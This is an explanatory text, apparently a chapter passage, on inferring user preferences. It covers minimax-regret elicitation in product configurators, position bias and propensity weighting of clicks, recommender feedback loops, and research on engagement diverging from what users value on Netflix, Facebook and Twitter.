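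Suppose a configurator shows a laptop weighing 1.8 kg for 900 euros, and the customer asks for a lighter one. Her request shows that she prefers less weight, but not how much she would pay for it. The configurator then offers two machines that are otherwise the same, one of 1.5 kg for 1,000 euros and one of 1.2 kg for 1,300. If she takes the 1.5 kg machine, the configurator can infer, without asking her for a number, that saving the first 300 grams was worth at least 100 euros to her and saving the next 300 grams no more than 300 euros.

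A critique depends on the example that prompted it. If the first laptop had weighed 1.1 kg, the customer might have complained about its small screen and never mentioned weight. Designers also have to decide how long a critique should count. If the software turns "lighter" and then "cheaper" into permanent requirements, soon no product may satisfy them all. If it treats them as preferences, a later comment can outweigh an earlier one.

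### Learning a utility function from answers

A configurator that trades price against battery life on a customer's behalf needs some estimate of what each is worth to her. The simplest utility function adds up one number for each attribute. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, call such models popular but restrictive, and use a sum over small groups of attributes instead. For a car buyer it might be

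u = f(battery, tow bar) + g(seats) + h(wheels)

Because the battery and the tow bar share a term, the large battery can be worth more to someone who tows.

The system does not need to know the whole function. As Boutilier and colleagues argue, it makes no difference how a customer ranks products that nobody can build, and a good recommendation often requires only a small part of her preferences. They keep the set U of all utility functions that fit her answers so far, and calculate how badly each product could turn out:

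R(x, x′) = the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) for any u in U

MR(x) = the largest R(x, x′) for any available product x′

R is the most she could lose by getting x instead of x′. MR, the maximum regret of x, is the most she could lose by getting x instead of whatever is best for her. The system proposes the product with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret.

For example, three laptops might each have scores for price and battery life, with cheaper laptops getting higher price scores. The customer's utility is w × price score + (1 − w) × battery score, and the system starts with only the constraint that w lies between 0 and 1.

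| Laptop | Price score | Battery score | Utility | Maximum regret at first | After she prefers A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8w | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.1w | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8w | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the customer cares only about the battery (w = 0), laptop A gives her 0.2 and C gives her 1.0, so A's shortfall is 0.8. If she cares only about price (w = 1), C has the same shortfall against A. B's largest shortfall is 0.4, against A, also at w = 1. The system proposes B because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three.

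The system then asks whether she prefers A or C, and she says A. Her answer means that 0.2 + 0.8w is greater than 1 − 0.8w, so w exceeds 0.5. The worst remaining case for A is a w just above 0.5, where A is worth about 0.60 and B about 0.65. A's maximum regret has fallen to 0.05, and the system proposes A.

One answer has reduced the largest possible loss from 0.4 to 0.05, although w could still be 0.55 or 0.95. The system can recommend a laptop without narrowing this range, because A is the best one for every w above 0.56. The opposite answer would have been just as useful, because it would have put w below 0.5 and let the system propose C with a maximum regret of 0.05. A second question, asking her to choose between A and B, would identify her best laptop for certain but could gain her at most 0.05. Boutilier and colleagues stop asking when minimax regret falls below a chosen level. *RIGA*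 (2023) uses the same rule and notes that a tolerance of zero leads to the customer's preferred product but requires more questions.

The guarantee depends on which question the configurator asks. For comparisons, Boutilier and colleagues suggest pairing the current proposal with the rival that produces its worst case, so the first question here would be "B or A?" If she said A, the search would be over, but if she said B, w could be anything below 0.56, and the best available guarantee would be 0.09, from laptop C. Asking "A or C?" instead would guarantee 0.05 whichever she chose. Boutilier and colleagues expected their rule to work well with comparisons but did not test it in that paper.

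Braziunas and Boutilier tested questions about whether one part of a product is worth more than some amount. People find it hard to put numbers on their own utility, so the system can instead ask whether they would take a particular car for certain or a gamble that gives them the best possible car with probability q and the worst one otherwise. If the customer chooses the certain car, its utility is at least q, on a scale from 0 for the worst car to 1 for the best. Braziunas and Boutilier add that people can meaningfully compare products on no more than five or six attributes. Most of their questions therefore vary a few attributes and hold the others fixed, and only a few concern whole products.

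Boutilier and colleagues simulated a car-rental problem with 150 unknown utility values. Minimax regret started at about 18 per cent of the best achievable utility, fell below 2 per cent after 80 questions, and was close to zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions. The best methods were to ask about uncertain values in the current proposal or its strongest rival. Always asking about the most uncertain value was simpler but worked less well, because it wasted questions on products that did not exist.

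These tests used simulated customers, whose utility functions the researchers drew at random and who always answered correctly. The researchers concede that 160 questions may be a lot for a typical consumer purchase, though they consider it reasonable when the stakes are high. They also leave aside the effects of wording, inconsistent answers and preferences that people form while answering. The guarantee holds only if the answers are right. If a laptop buyer with w = 0.3 says A by mistake, she gets a utility of 0.44 when C would have given her 0.76. That is a loss of 0.32, although the guarantee was that she would lose no more than 0.05.

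Another objection is that minimax regret is too cautious. A seller who knew from past sales that customers' average w was 0.7 could propose A at once, because its expected utility is 0.76, compared with 0.63 for B. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reliable distributions over utility functions are hard to obtain, and that a good average doesn't help the customer who gets a bad product. This reply is strongest for a new or rarely bought product. A seller with a million recorded sessions could use them to choose the first proposal and still use regret to decide when to stop asking questions.

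### Settings chosen for the user

Setting phone permissions is a configuration problem that nearly everyone has. Each app has a variable for each kind of data it requests, usually with the values "allow" and "deny". Liu, Andersen and colleagues, in *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, estimate that an average user with fifty or more apps may have to make at least 100 such decisions. They argue that no default suits everybody, because people differ so much in what they are willing to share.

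The assistant built by Liu, Andersen and colleagues combines a user's answers with the choices of similar people. *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, an early draft of the research, reports that a first study collected the preferences of 84 Android users to build the recommendations. A new user answers a few questions about apps on her own phone. The assistant then assigns her to a profile of like-minded users and recommends settings, which she can accept or reject.

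Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested the assistant in 2016 with 72 people on their own phones (*Follow My Recommendations*). Of these, 49 had the assistant and 23 did not (Spice 2016, *It's Automatic*). Those who had it adopted 78.7 per cent of its recommendations. Both groups then received daily messages about surprising behaviour by their apps, such as repeatedly passing on their location to a third party. Despite these messages, the people with the assistant changed only 5.1 per cent of the settings they had adopted from it. At the end, they were more comfortable with their settings than the people without it.

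The adoption rate alone is weak evidence that the recommendations matched people's preferences, since someone faced with 100 decisions may accept almost any sensible advice. The low rate of later changes is better evidence, because the messages gave people reasons to reconsider and the researchers report that people engaged with the messages. Some may still have left a setting alone out of inertia. Another group, given recommendations from a randomly chosen profile, would have shown how much of the 78.7 per cent adoption rate was due to the profiling.

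Spice suggests that such an assistant may eventually be trustworthy enough to make many of these decisions automatically. That would save users more effort but remove the step in which they can reject a recommendation. The assistant would then have to learn of its mistakes from later corrections, which users make only if they notice the setting.

The Nest learning thermostat, on sale since 2011, builds a heating schedule from the changes people make by hand. If someone turns up the heat one evening because a guest is ill, the device can treat the change as a habit. The owner may then have to turn the heat down on later evenings, and the device could misinterpret those corrections too, because a temperature change doesn't show why someone made it.

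Field evidence on product configurators is harder to find. The Dell example is an illustration, and the car-rental test is a simulation. In 2021 Felfernig and colleagues still listed experiments to compare their methods as future work. They also considered measuring the quality of a recommendation for a complex product an open problem. A completed purchase is a poor measure by itself, because a customer may buy a car after giving up on the options she wanted most.

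### Language models as an interface

All these methods require someone to express wishes in the product model's terms. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Product Line Scoping* (2025) proposes large language models as a conversational interface for teams that decide which features a product range will offer. Team members could ask complex questions in ordinary language without understanding the formal model. The language model could also flag combinations that may be technically infeasible and explain why.

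A shop could offer its customers a similar interface. A buyer might type that she wants "something light for the train that can edit video", and the language model might translate this into a weight below 1.4 kg and at least 16 GB of memory. A constraint solver could then ensure that the parts fit together, which a language model alone cannot guarantee. But the solver cannot check whether 1.4 kg is what she meant by "light". If she would have accepted 1.5 kg, a hard limit removes the laptop she would have chosen, without her knowing. The configurator can reduce this risk by showing her the translated requirements and treating the weight limit as a preference she can trade against price.

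## Users can choose only from what they are shown

Customers of a configurator see only the options its constraints allow, and users of a recommender see only a tiny part of its catalogue. Inferring preferences from their choices assumes that they considered the alternatives, which can fail to hold for several reasons. Selection bias arises when the system never shows an item. A viewer might love a series about lighthouses, but if the retrieval stage never picks it, her log looks the same as if she hated it. Position bias arises when an item is on the page but the user is less likely to look at it because of its position. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) states that higher-ranked results are more likely to attract clicks even when they are not the most relevant. A feedback loop arises when the system trains on clicks that its own earlier rankings helped produce,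 so a small initial error can grow.

### What people look at and what they click

Some of the most direct evidence comes from tracking people's eyes as they search the web. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had students answer ten questions using Google and obtained full eye-movement data for 29 students. The students read the results roughly from top to bottom, and their attention dropped sharply around the sixth or seventh result, where most would have had to scroll. They looked at the first two summaries about equally often but clicked far more on the first.

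The students may have favoured the first result because it was better, or because they trusted Google to put the better result first. To find out, Joachims and colleagues ran a second study in which some participants unknowingly received the top two results in swapped order, and separate judges rated the summaries for relevance. When the judges preferred the result in first place, participants clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges preferred the result in second place, participants still clicked on the first alone 10 times, and on the second alone 7 times. Relevance affected clicks, but so did position, even for results that people usually looked at. The researchers call this effect of position trust bias. The sample was small, with usable eye-tracking data from five people in the swapped condition.

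Other participants received Google's results in reverse order. They clicked further down the page, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66, but the results they clicked on were less relevant. A click therefore depends partly on the quality of the other items on the page.

This suggests treating clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably thought the third looked better. In the first study, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. Joachims (2007) later reported that such comparisons were also reasonably accurate across a series of reworded searches. But the rule compares a clicked item only with skipped items above it, so every preference it infers goes against the existing order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims,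 Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) notes that a system trained this way tends to reverse the ranking it started from.

Unlike people using a search engine, people browsing a social media feed have not asked for anything in particular, and neighbouring posts may have nothing in common. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each containing ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three to read further. The researchers rotated the posts so that different participants saw the same post at different ranks, with nearly the same neighbours. The odds of selecting a post (the probability of selecting it divided by the probability of not selecting it) were about two thirds higher when it was at the top than when it was at ranks 6 to 10. A participant's declared interest in the post's topic raised the odds by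 only 40 per cent.

Few participants seemed to notice that position affected their choices. Only 4.6 per cent named it as a reason, while 94 per cent named the content. Participants also rated posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and these ratings did not differy significantly by rank. However, the rating form covered the feed, so participants may no longer have had a post's rank in mind when they rated it. The experiment also used still images and showed only ten posts at a time. Without eye tracking, it can't distinguish whether participants overlooked posts lower in the feed or trusted those near the top.

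### Dividing each click by the chance that someone saw the item

An operator who knows how often people look at each position can correct the click counts. Let p be the probability that a user examines the item at a given position, called the propensity, and let v be the probability that a user who examines the item clicks on it. If nobody clicks without looking, and looking depends only on position, then

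probability of a click = p × v

Showing the item N times produces N × p × v clicks on average. Dividing by p leaves N × v, the number of clicks the item would have received if everyone had looked at it. This is inverse propensity weighting, in which each click counts as 1/p clicks.

Suppose a service shows two clips 1,000 times each. Clip A is in a position where users always look at it, and it gets 100 clicks. Clip B is in a position where users look at it only 40 per cent of the time, and it gets 60. Users therefore saw clip B about 400 times and clicked on it 15 per cent of those times, compared with 10 per cent for clip A. Dividing 60 by 0.4 gives an estimate of the clicks clip B would have received if users had always looked at it, which is 150, more than clip A received.

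The same reasoning works for a single click, which matters for searches that only one person ever makes. Assume for the moment that users click on every relevant item they examine and on nothing else. A relevant item then produces a click with probability p and no click with probability 1 − p, so its expected weighted count is

p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1

On average, every relevant item counts exactly once, wherever it stood. Joachims and colleagues use this to judge a new ranking by the clicks on an old one. A good ranking puts relevant results near the top, so they estimate the sum of the positions that the new ranking would give them:

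Σ (new position / p)

Each clicked result adds its rank in the new ranking divided by p, the propensity of the position where the user clicked it. If users examined that position 40 per cent of the time and the new ranking would put the result third, it adds 3/0.4 = 7.5 to the sum. Training selects the ranking rule with the lowest sum. Because the sum leaves out unclicked results, the system does not have to decide whether a user rejected an item or missed it, whereas the matrix factorisation method of Hu and colleagues counts an unwatched programme as weakly disliked.

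People also click by mistake. Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such mistakes do not change which ranking comes out best, provided that users who look at an item are more likely to click on it if it is relevant. They assume that neither click rate varies with position. Trust bias violates this assumption because people click on poor results at the top that they would ignore further down. The model then needs separate click probabilities for each position.

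### The price of rare views

The correction becomes unreliable when propensities are low. If users examine a position 1 per cent of the time, each click there counts as 100. Suppose a clip appears in that position 1,000 times, and 10 per cent of users who examine it would click. About ten users examine it, and on average one clicks. The corrected count should be 100, but there is a 37 per cent chance of no clicks, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, which gives at least 200. In a position everyone examines, the same clip would usually get between 80 and 120 clicks. Matching that precision in the position examined 1 per cent of the time would take about 111,000 showings.

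Engineers often make the estimate vary less by setting a minimum propensity, a technique called clipping. With a minimum of 0.1, a click at a position with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 10 clicks instead of 100. The estimate for an item shown only at that position is then ten times too low on average. Joachims and colleagues tested the trade-off with simulated clicks. With little data, a system that ignored position bias did better than one that used unclipped weights. As clicks accumulated, the weighted system approached the quality of one trained on complete relevance judgements, while the system that ignored position bias hardly improved. They also found that setting small propensities somewhat too high did little harm, but setting them too low could do a lot of harm.

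### Where the propensities come from

It is hard to tell from a log alone whether the fifth item got few clicks because few users looked at it or because few wanted it. The operator can separate the two by swapping the first and fifth items on a random sample of visits. If the item that normally comes first gets clicks on 30 per cent of visits at the top and on 12 per cent in fifth place, the difference must come from the position, since the item is the same. The fifth position then has 0.4 times the propensity of the first. These ratios are enough to compare rankings, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranking comes out best.

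For a week, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with a random one from the first 21. The lowest propensity they estimated was about 0.12. They then compared a system trained with propensity weights against one trained without them by mixing the two sets of results in a single list and counting which set got more clicks. The weighted system won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

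Swapping only rearranges items already on the list. If the system never shows an item, its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight, so no weighting of old logs can correct this kind of selection bias. The proof above requires every relevant item to have some chance of being seen. Operators can provide that chance by filling a few places with items drawn at random and recording the probability of each draw.

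Random places are scarce, however. A service that fills 100 million places a day and gives 1 per cent of them to random draws from a million items shows each item this way only about once a day. It therefore has to pool what it learns across similar items and users, so the results depend on how it measures similarity. Random draws also give users worse recommendations. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that making all of Netflix's recommendations random would cut engagement by 16 per cent, though a 1 per cent share would presumably reduce it far less.

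The same weighting is useful whenever some evidence is more likely than other evidence to reach the operator. Survey researchers use it when some groups answer less often than others, and a configurator could apply it to options far down a long menu.

### When a system learns from its own choices

Suppose two clips are equally good, so that 10 per cent of the people who see either one click on it. By chance, the service puts clip A first, where everyone looks, and clip B where 40 per cent look. After 1,000 visits, clip A has 100 clicks and clip B has 40. A system trained on these counts keeps clip A first, and after another 1,000 visits the totals are 200 and 80. Clip A's lead has doubled from 60 clicks to 120, even though the clips are equally good. Dividing each total by the clip's propensity, the share of visitors who look at it, would have given 200 for both.

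In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated how this affects communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At every step, each user chose one item, based on what they knew of their own taste and where the recommender had placed the item. Some recommenders trained once, and others retrained at every step on all the behaviour so far. For comparison, an ideal recommender ranked items by each user's true taste.

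The researchers measured how alike two users' histories were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and four in common score 4/16 = 0.25. After a single round of training, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect then faded. With repeated retraining, their histories grew steadily more alike than under the ideal recommender, without a matching improvement in how well the items suited them. This happened with every method except random recommendation. Users whose recommendations suited them worst tended to have histories most like their nearest neighbour's.

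Chaney and colleagues held users' tastes fixed, so only behaviour converged. An analyst who had only the logs would have concluded that people's preferences were becoming more alike. Chaney and colleagues also made a first attempt at weighting the data, which improved the recommendations and reduced the excess similarity, but they left a full test to later work.

Results from real platforms are less uniform. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. One group saw personalised podcast suggestions, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of the same age, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast plays by 28.90 per cent. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories per person was 11.51 per cent lower with personalisation,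 but this figure doesn't isolate the effect on each person's listening, because personalisation also changed who listened. Differences between listeners grew by 5.96 per cent.

Spotify's listeners thus became less alike, whereas Chaney's simulated users became more alike. These results are compatible because Spotify calculated its suggestions before the experiment and did not update them, so there was no feedback loop. In addition, the comparison group saw popular podcasts, which tend to make people's listening similar.

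An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which Holtz and colleagues discuss, had the opposite result: recommendations left each person's variety unchanged or raised it, but reduced variety across all users. This can happen if, for example, four people listen to A, B, C and D respectively, and a recommender moves them all to A and B. Each person then hears two items instead of one, but the group as a whole hears two instead of four.

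Simulations based on real shopping and listening data suggest that the apparent effect of recommendations on variety also depends on what is compared. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulated shoppers who relied more on recommendations each bought a wider range of products, but mostly by adding items that were already popular. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that comparing users at the end of a simulation can make stronger reliance appear to increase individual variety. When reliance was held constant, however, individual variety fell over time for every recommender and dataset tested. Evidence on the retraining loop still comes largely from simulations.

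Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how much of what people watch on Netflix is due to recommendations, using a model fitted to the viewing of two million users. They compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of the gap came from the first user's existing inclination towards the title. Another 42 per cent arose because recommendations had a larger effect on the people Netflix had targeted, and 7 per cent was the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. On these figures, an analyst who attributed the whole gap to taste would overstate the difference in taste nearly twofold. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and the split assumes that what the system showed was as good as random once the model had accounted for the data behind the recommendations. A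 separate randomised experiment supported the model's predictions of what people watch instead when recommendations change, with a correlation of 0.86.

### What a corrected click measures

Even with exact propensities and enough random exposure, the weighting estimates what users would click on if they saw it. Chaney and colleagues say that, with implicit feedback, the quantity to estimate is the probability that the user selects the item. In the example above, the weighting moved clip B ahead of clip A because 15 per cent of the users who saw clip B clicked on it. If they clicked because of a misleading title, the correction shows more people a disappointing clip.

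Search users also click before they have read the page. In the second study by Joachims and colleagues, comparisons based on clicks matched the judges' ratings of the summaries 83.1 per cent of the time and their ratings of the pages themselves 78.2 per cent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect a difference in this direction if some summaries make pages look better than they are. The live test of propensity weighting also used clicks to decide which system performed better, so it does not settle whether clicks reflect the quality of the pages. Zielnicki and colleagues can estimate how much extra viewing Netflix's recommendations produce, but they make no precise claim about how much the recommendations are worth to viewers.

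## Why people engage with things they do not value

Correcting a log for what users saw does not show whether they valued what they chose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who stands next to a bowl of crisps and eats nearly all of them. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps and want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl because he can't stop eating while it is within reach. The host sees the same nearly empty bowl in both cases. The host could refill a bowl of salad with more confidence.

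Kleinberg and colleagues think a platform can produce a feed that people regret using even without a profit motive. Critics often blame advertising for such feeds, since platforms earn more when users stay longer, so the researchers leave profit out of their model. The platform operator in the model wants only to make users happy, but can observe only how long they stay.

### A user with two selves

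In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. She consumes items one after another, and for each she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Each item gives the reflective system an average benefit of v while its interest lasts. After each item, that interest continues with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to the reflective system. Each item also appeals to the impulsive system with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. When an item does appeal to the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

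A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective system wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive system keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the two gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

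The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the expected value is negative.

If q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the user wants five items on average, worth a total of 5 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5 to her. The rest depends on how moreish the content is.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
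| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 if she came, but she stays away | −1.5 if she came |

As p rises to 0.7, sessions get longer while the visit loses nearly all its value. Sessions are longest at p = 0.714, where they last 7.5 items and give her no net benefit. A little beyond that point she goes "cold turkey", as heavy users sometimes do when they announce that they are deleting their accounts. At p = 0.8, for example, a visit would last nine items and leave her worse off by 1.5, so she never opens the app and the operator records no sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if an operator can change only the moreishness of the content, the setting that maximises engagement always reduces the user's net benefit to zero.

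An operator could not tell from session length alone that the value of a visit had fallen. Suppose new content in an A/B test raises the average session from 6 items to 7.3. This could happen because the content is more moreish, with p up from 0.5 to 0.7, in which case the value of a visit falls from 1.5 to 0.2. It could also happen because the content holds the reflective system's interest for longer, with q up from 0.8 to 0.842, in which case the value rises to 2.2.

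The user in this model knows how good a typical visit is, so she quits once visits become bad for her. A user who underestimated p would keep returning after that point, and the operator would not see the sudden drop. The model also assumes that her tastes stay the same and that every item comes from the same mix of content.

### When engagement is a good guide

If p is zero, the user stops when she has had enough, and longer sessions often mean she is getting more out of them. But engagement can mislead even then. Consider two sets of repair videos, both with p = 0. The first explains quickly how to fix a dripping tap, so that v = 3 and q = 0.5, and the viewer watches two videos for a total benefit of 4. The second spreads the same advice over more videos, so that v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and she watches five for a total benefit of 2.5. An operator who maximises engagement would choose the second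 set.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, there are only two ways for the most engaging content to be worse for the user than the best available content. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. It follows that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. If p never exceeds a, and v always lies within b of some central value v₀, then an operator who maximises engagement costs the user at most

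2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the length of a session with the best content. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 5, the loss is at most 0.67. The limit increases with T because a small loss on each item adds up over a long session.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v = 1.5 + 0.8p and q stays at 0.8, the value of a visit rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.86. Over the same points, session length rises from 5 items to 6 and then to nearly 11. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only in the first part of this range. People also differ in which foods or videos they can't resist.

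An operator can look for signs of moreishness beyond session length. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people visit, the content may have become harder to leave and less worth coming for. A break in the feed gives the reflective system a chance to take over, so if many users leave at that point, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted. An operator could also compare how autoplay affects different topics. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish.

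Offering more choice can have a similar effect. In an extension of the model, the user picks from several previews, any of which may trigger the impulsive system. If each preview has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67 per cent. A longer list also gives the reflective system better options, so some choice is good for the user. The number of previews that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions.

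### The inversion argument

In *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), the same three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig turned this into a general criticism of software that learns from behaviour. They imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner used to control his weakness for Doritos by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that he always finishes them, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them. Its maker earns nothing from the food and wants only satisfied customers, yet the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

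1. The software learns to predict behaviour, because behaviour is what its data record.

2. Its purpose is usually something else. People buy the pantry because they want it to stock what they prefer, and a preference is a state of mind, which the data do not record.

3. Behaviour departs from preference in systematic ways. People give in to temptation, act without thinking and explore less than they would like to.

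4. More data improve the prediction of behaviour, but do not show how far that behaviour departs from preference.

They conclude that designers need a theory of how states of mind produce behaviour, so they can infer the state of mind from the behaviour. They call this inversion and compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure only how long a sound takes to come back. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs to know from physics how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity.

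The second premise depends on what the operator wants, since an operator who cares only about clicks has no inversion problem. The fourth is easiest to see when the right answer is known. Baseball's rules define the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in an irregular oval that is wider and shorter. A robot trained on their calls would learn the oval, and a million more calls would help it draw the oval more precisely without revealing the rectangle.

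The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that behaviour departs from preference, but the size of the gap probably varies with the person, the item and the situation. Kleinberg et al. say they struggled to think of cases where behaviour simply reflects a state of mind. Perfect matches may be that rare, but an approximate match is often enough. For example, a pantry system that always keeps its owner from running out of milk has inferred the owner's preference for milk well enough.

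They accept that inversion will be imperfect. Their example of partial success is the correction of clicks for position bias, which engineers managed while knowing little about what searchers were thinking. A similar approach to impulse might compare quick actions with slower ones. If many people click on an article but few read it to the end, the clicks are probably a poor guide to its value. Impulse affects the slower action less but still affects it, so the designer still needs a theory to estimate what people would do if they deliberated fully.

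Combining many kinds of behaviour, as X's ranking formula does, is not enough without knowing how each kind relates to value. Kleinberg et al. admit that the formal methods they call for do not yet exist. AI researchers have also proved limits on what anyone can infer about preferences from behaviour without assumptions about how the two are related.

### Quick choices and deliberate ones

If impulse distorts what recommenders learn, a recommender trained on quick reactions should show more distortion than one trained on careful choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this using prejudice as the distortion, because snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones.

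A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study that began with a laboratory experiment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to make choices either in a rush or with no time pressure, and people favoured their own group more when rushed. The researchers then used the choices to train a recommender that ranked film reviews, and it showed more bias when trained on the rushed choices. The bias was easier to detect in the recommender's rankings than in the choices themselves, perhaps because a model trained on many choices keeps the shared tendency and averages out random variation.

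Agan and colleagues examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through and react to fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. In News Feed, white users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and there was a similar bias between Muslims and Hindus in India. The researchers found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions. According to Kleinberg et al., the bias in News Feed remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts' content. When the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, the answers favoured neither group.

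The comparison between the two algorithms is suggestive but not conclusive, because ranking posts differs from suggesting friends in many ways besides how quickly people decide. The laboratory experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of speed, since only the time pressure differed. Together, the comparison and the experiment support the third premise of the inversion argument for at least one kind of distortion. The users' answers suggest that many users would not endorse the result.

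### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

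The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers usually vary from one tweet to another.

| Participants' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
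| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. If time spent reflected what people wanted, they should have preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected. They did so only slightly across all tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Milli and colleagues had also predicted that the engagement ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms test whether their algorithms bring people back. Readers felt a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

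Twitter's ranking did worse than a chronological list for political tweets, where anger increased most, but it did not give people a feed they disliked overall. These results therefore support a narrower claim than people often make about social media. The chronological list came from accounts people followed, so the comparison also helps to rule out the explanation that they had chosen to follow angry accounts.

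In a further analysis, the researchers built a third feed for each person, ranked by stated preference. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

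This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion, where people's stated preferences were less biased than their behaviour. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. A reader may still want to hear less from her opponents after thinking about it. If so, a designer who wants to show her opposing views needs a reason other than her stated preference. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking equally wanted tweets so that those without hostility towards political opponents came first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

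Both results have limits. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. With a larger pool, it might have included civil tweets from the other side. The participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row may also have tired them, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks.

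### Clicks that people regret

If impulsive use is bad for people, a recommender might keep more of its users by no longer counting such use as success. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. They call it "tolerance" when someone opens an item out of curiosity, finds that she doesn't want it and carries on for a while anyway.

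Two surveys run through a large community of Chinese software developers received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the second, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or had wasted their time after looking at something for a long while and finding it uninteresting. Seventy per cent said they would eventually stop using a platform if this kept happening. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the questions described a bad experience and asked for a yes or no, and people who say they would leave often don't.

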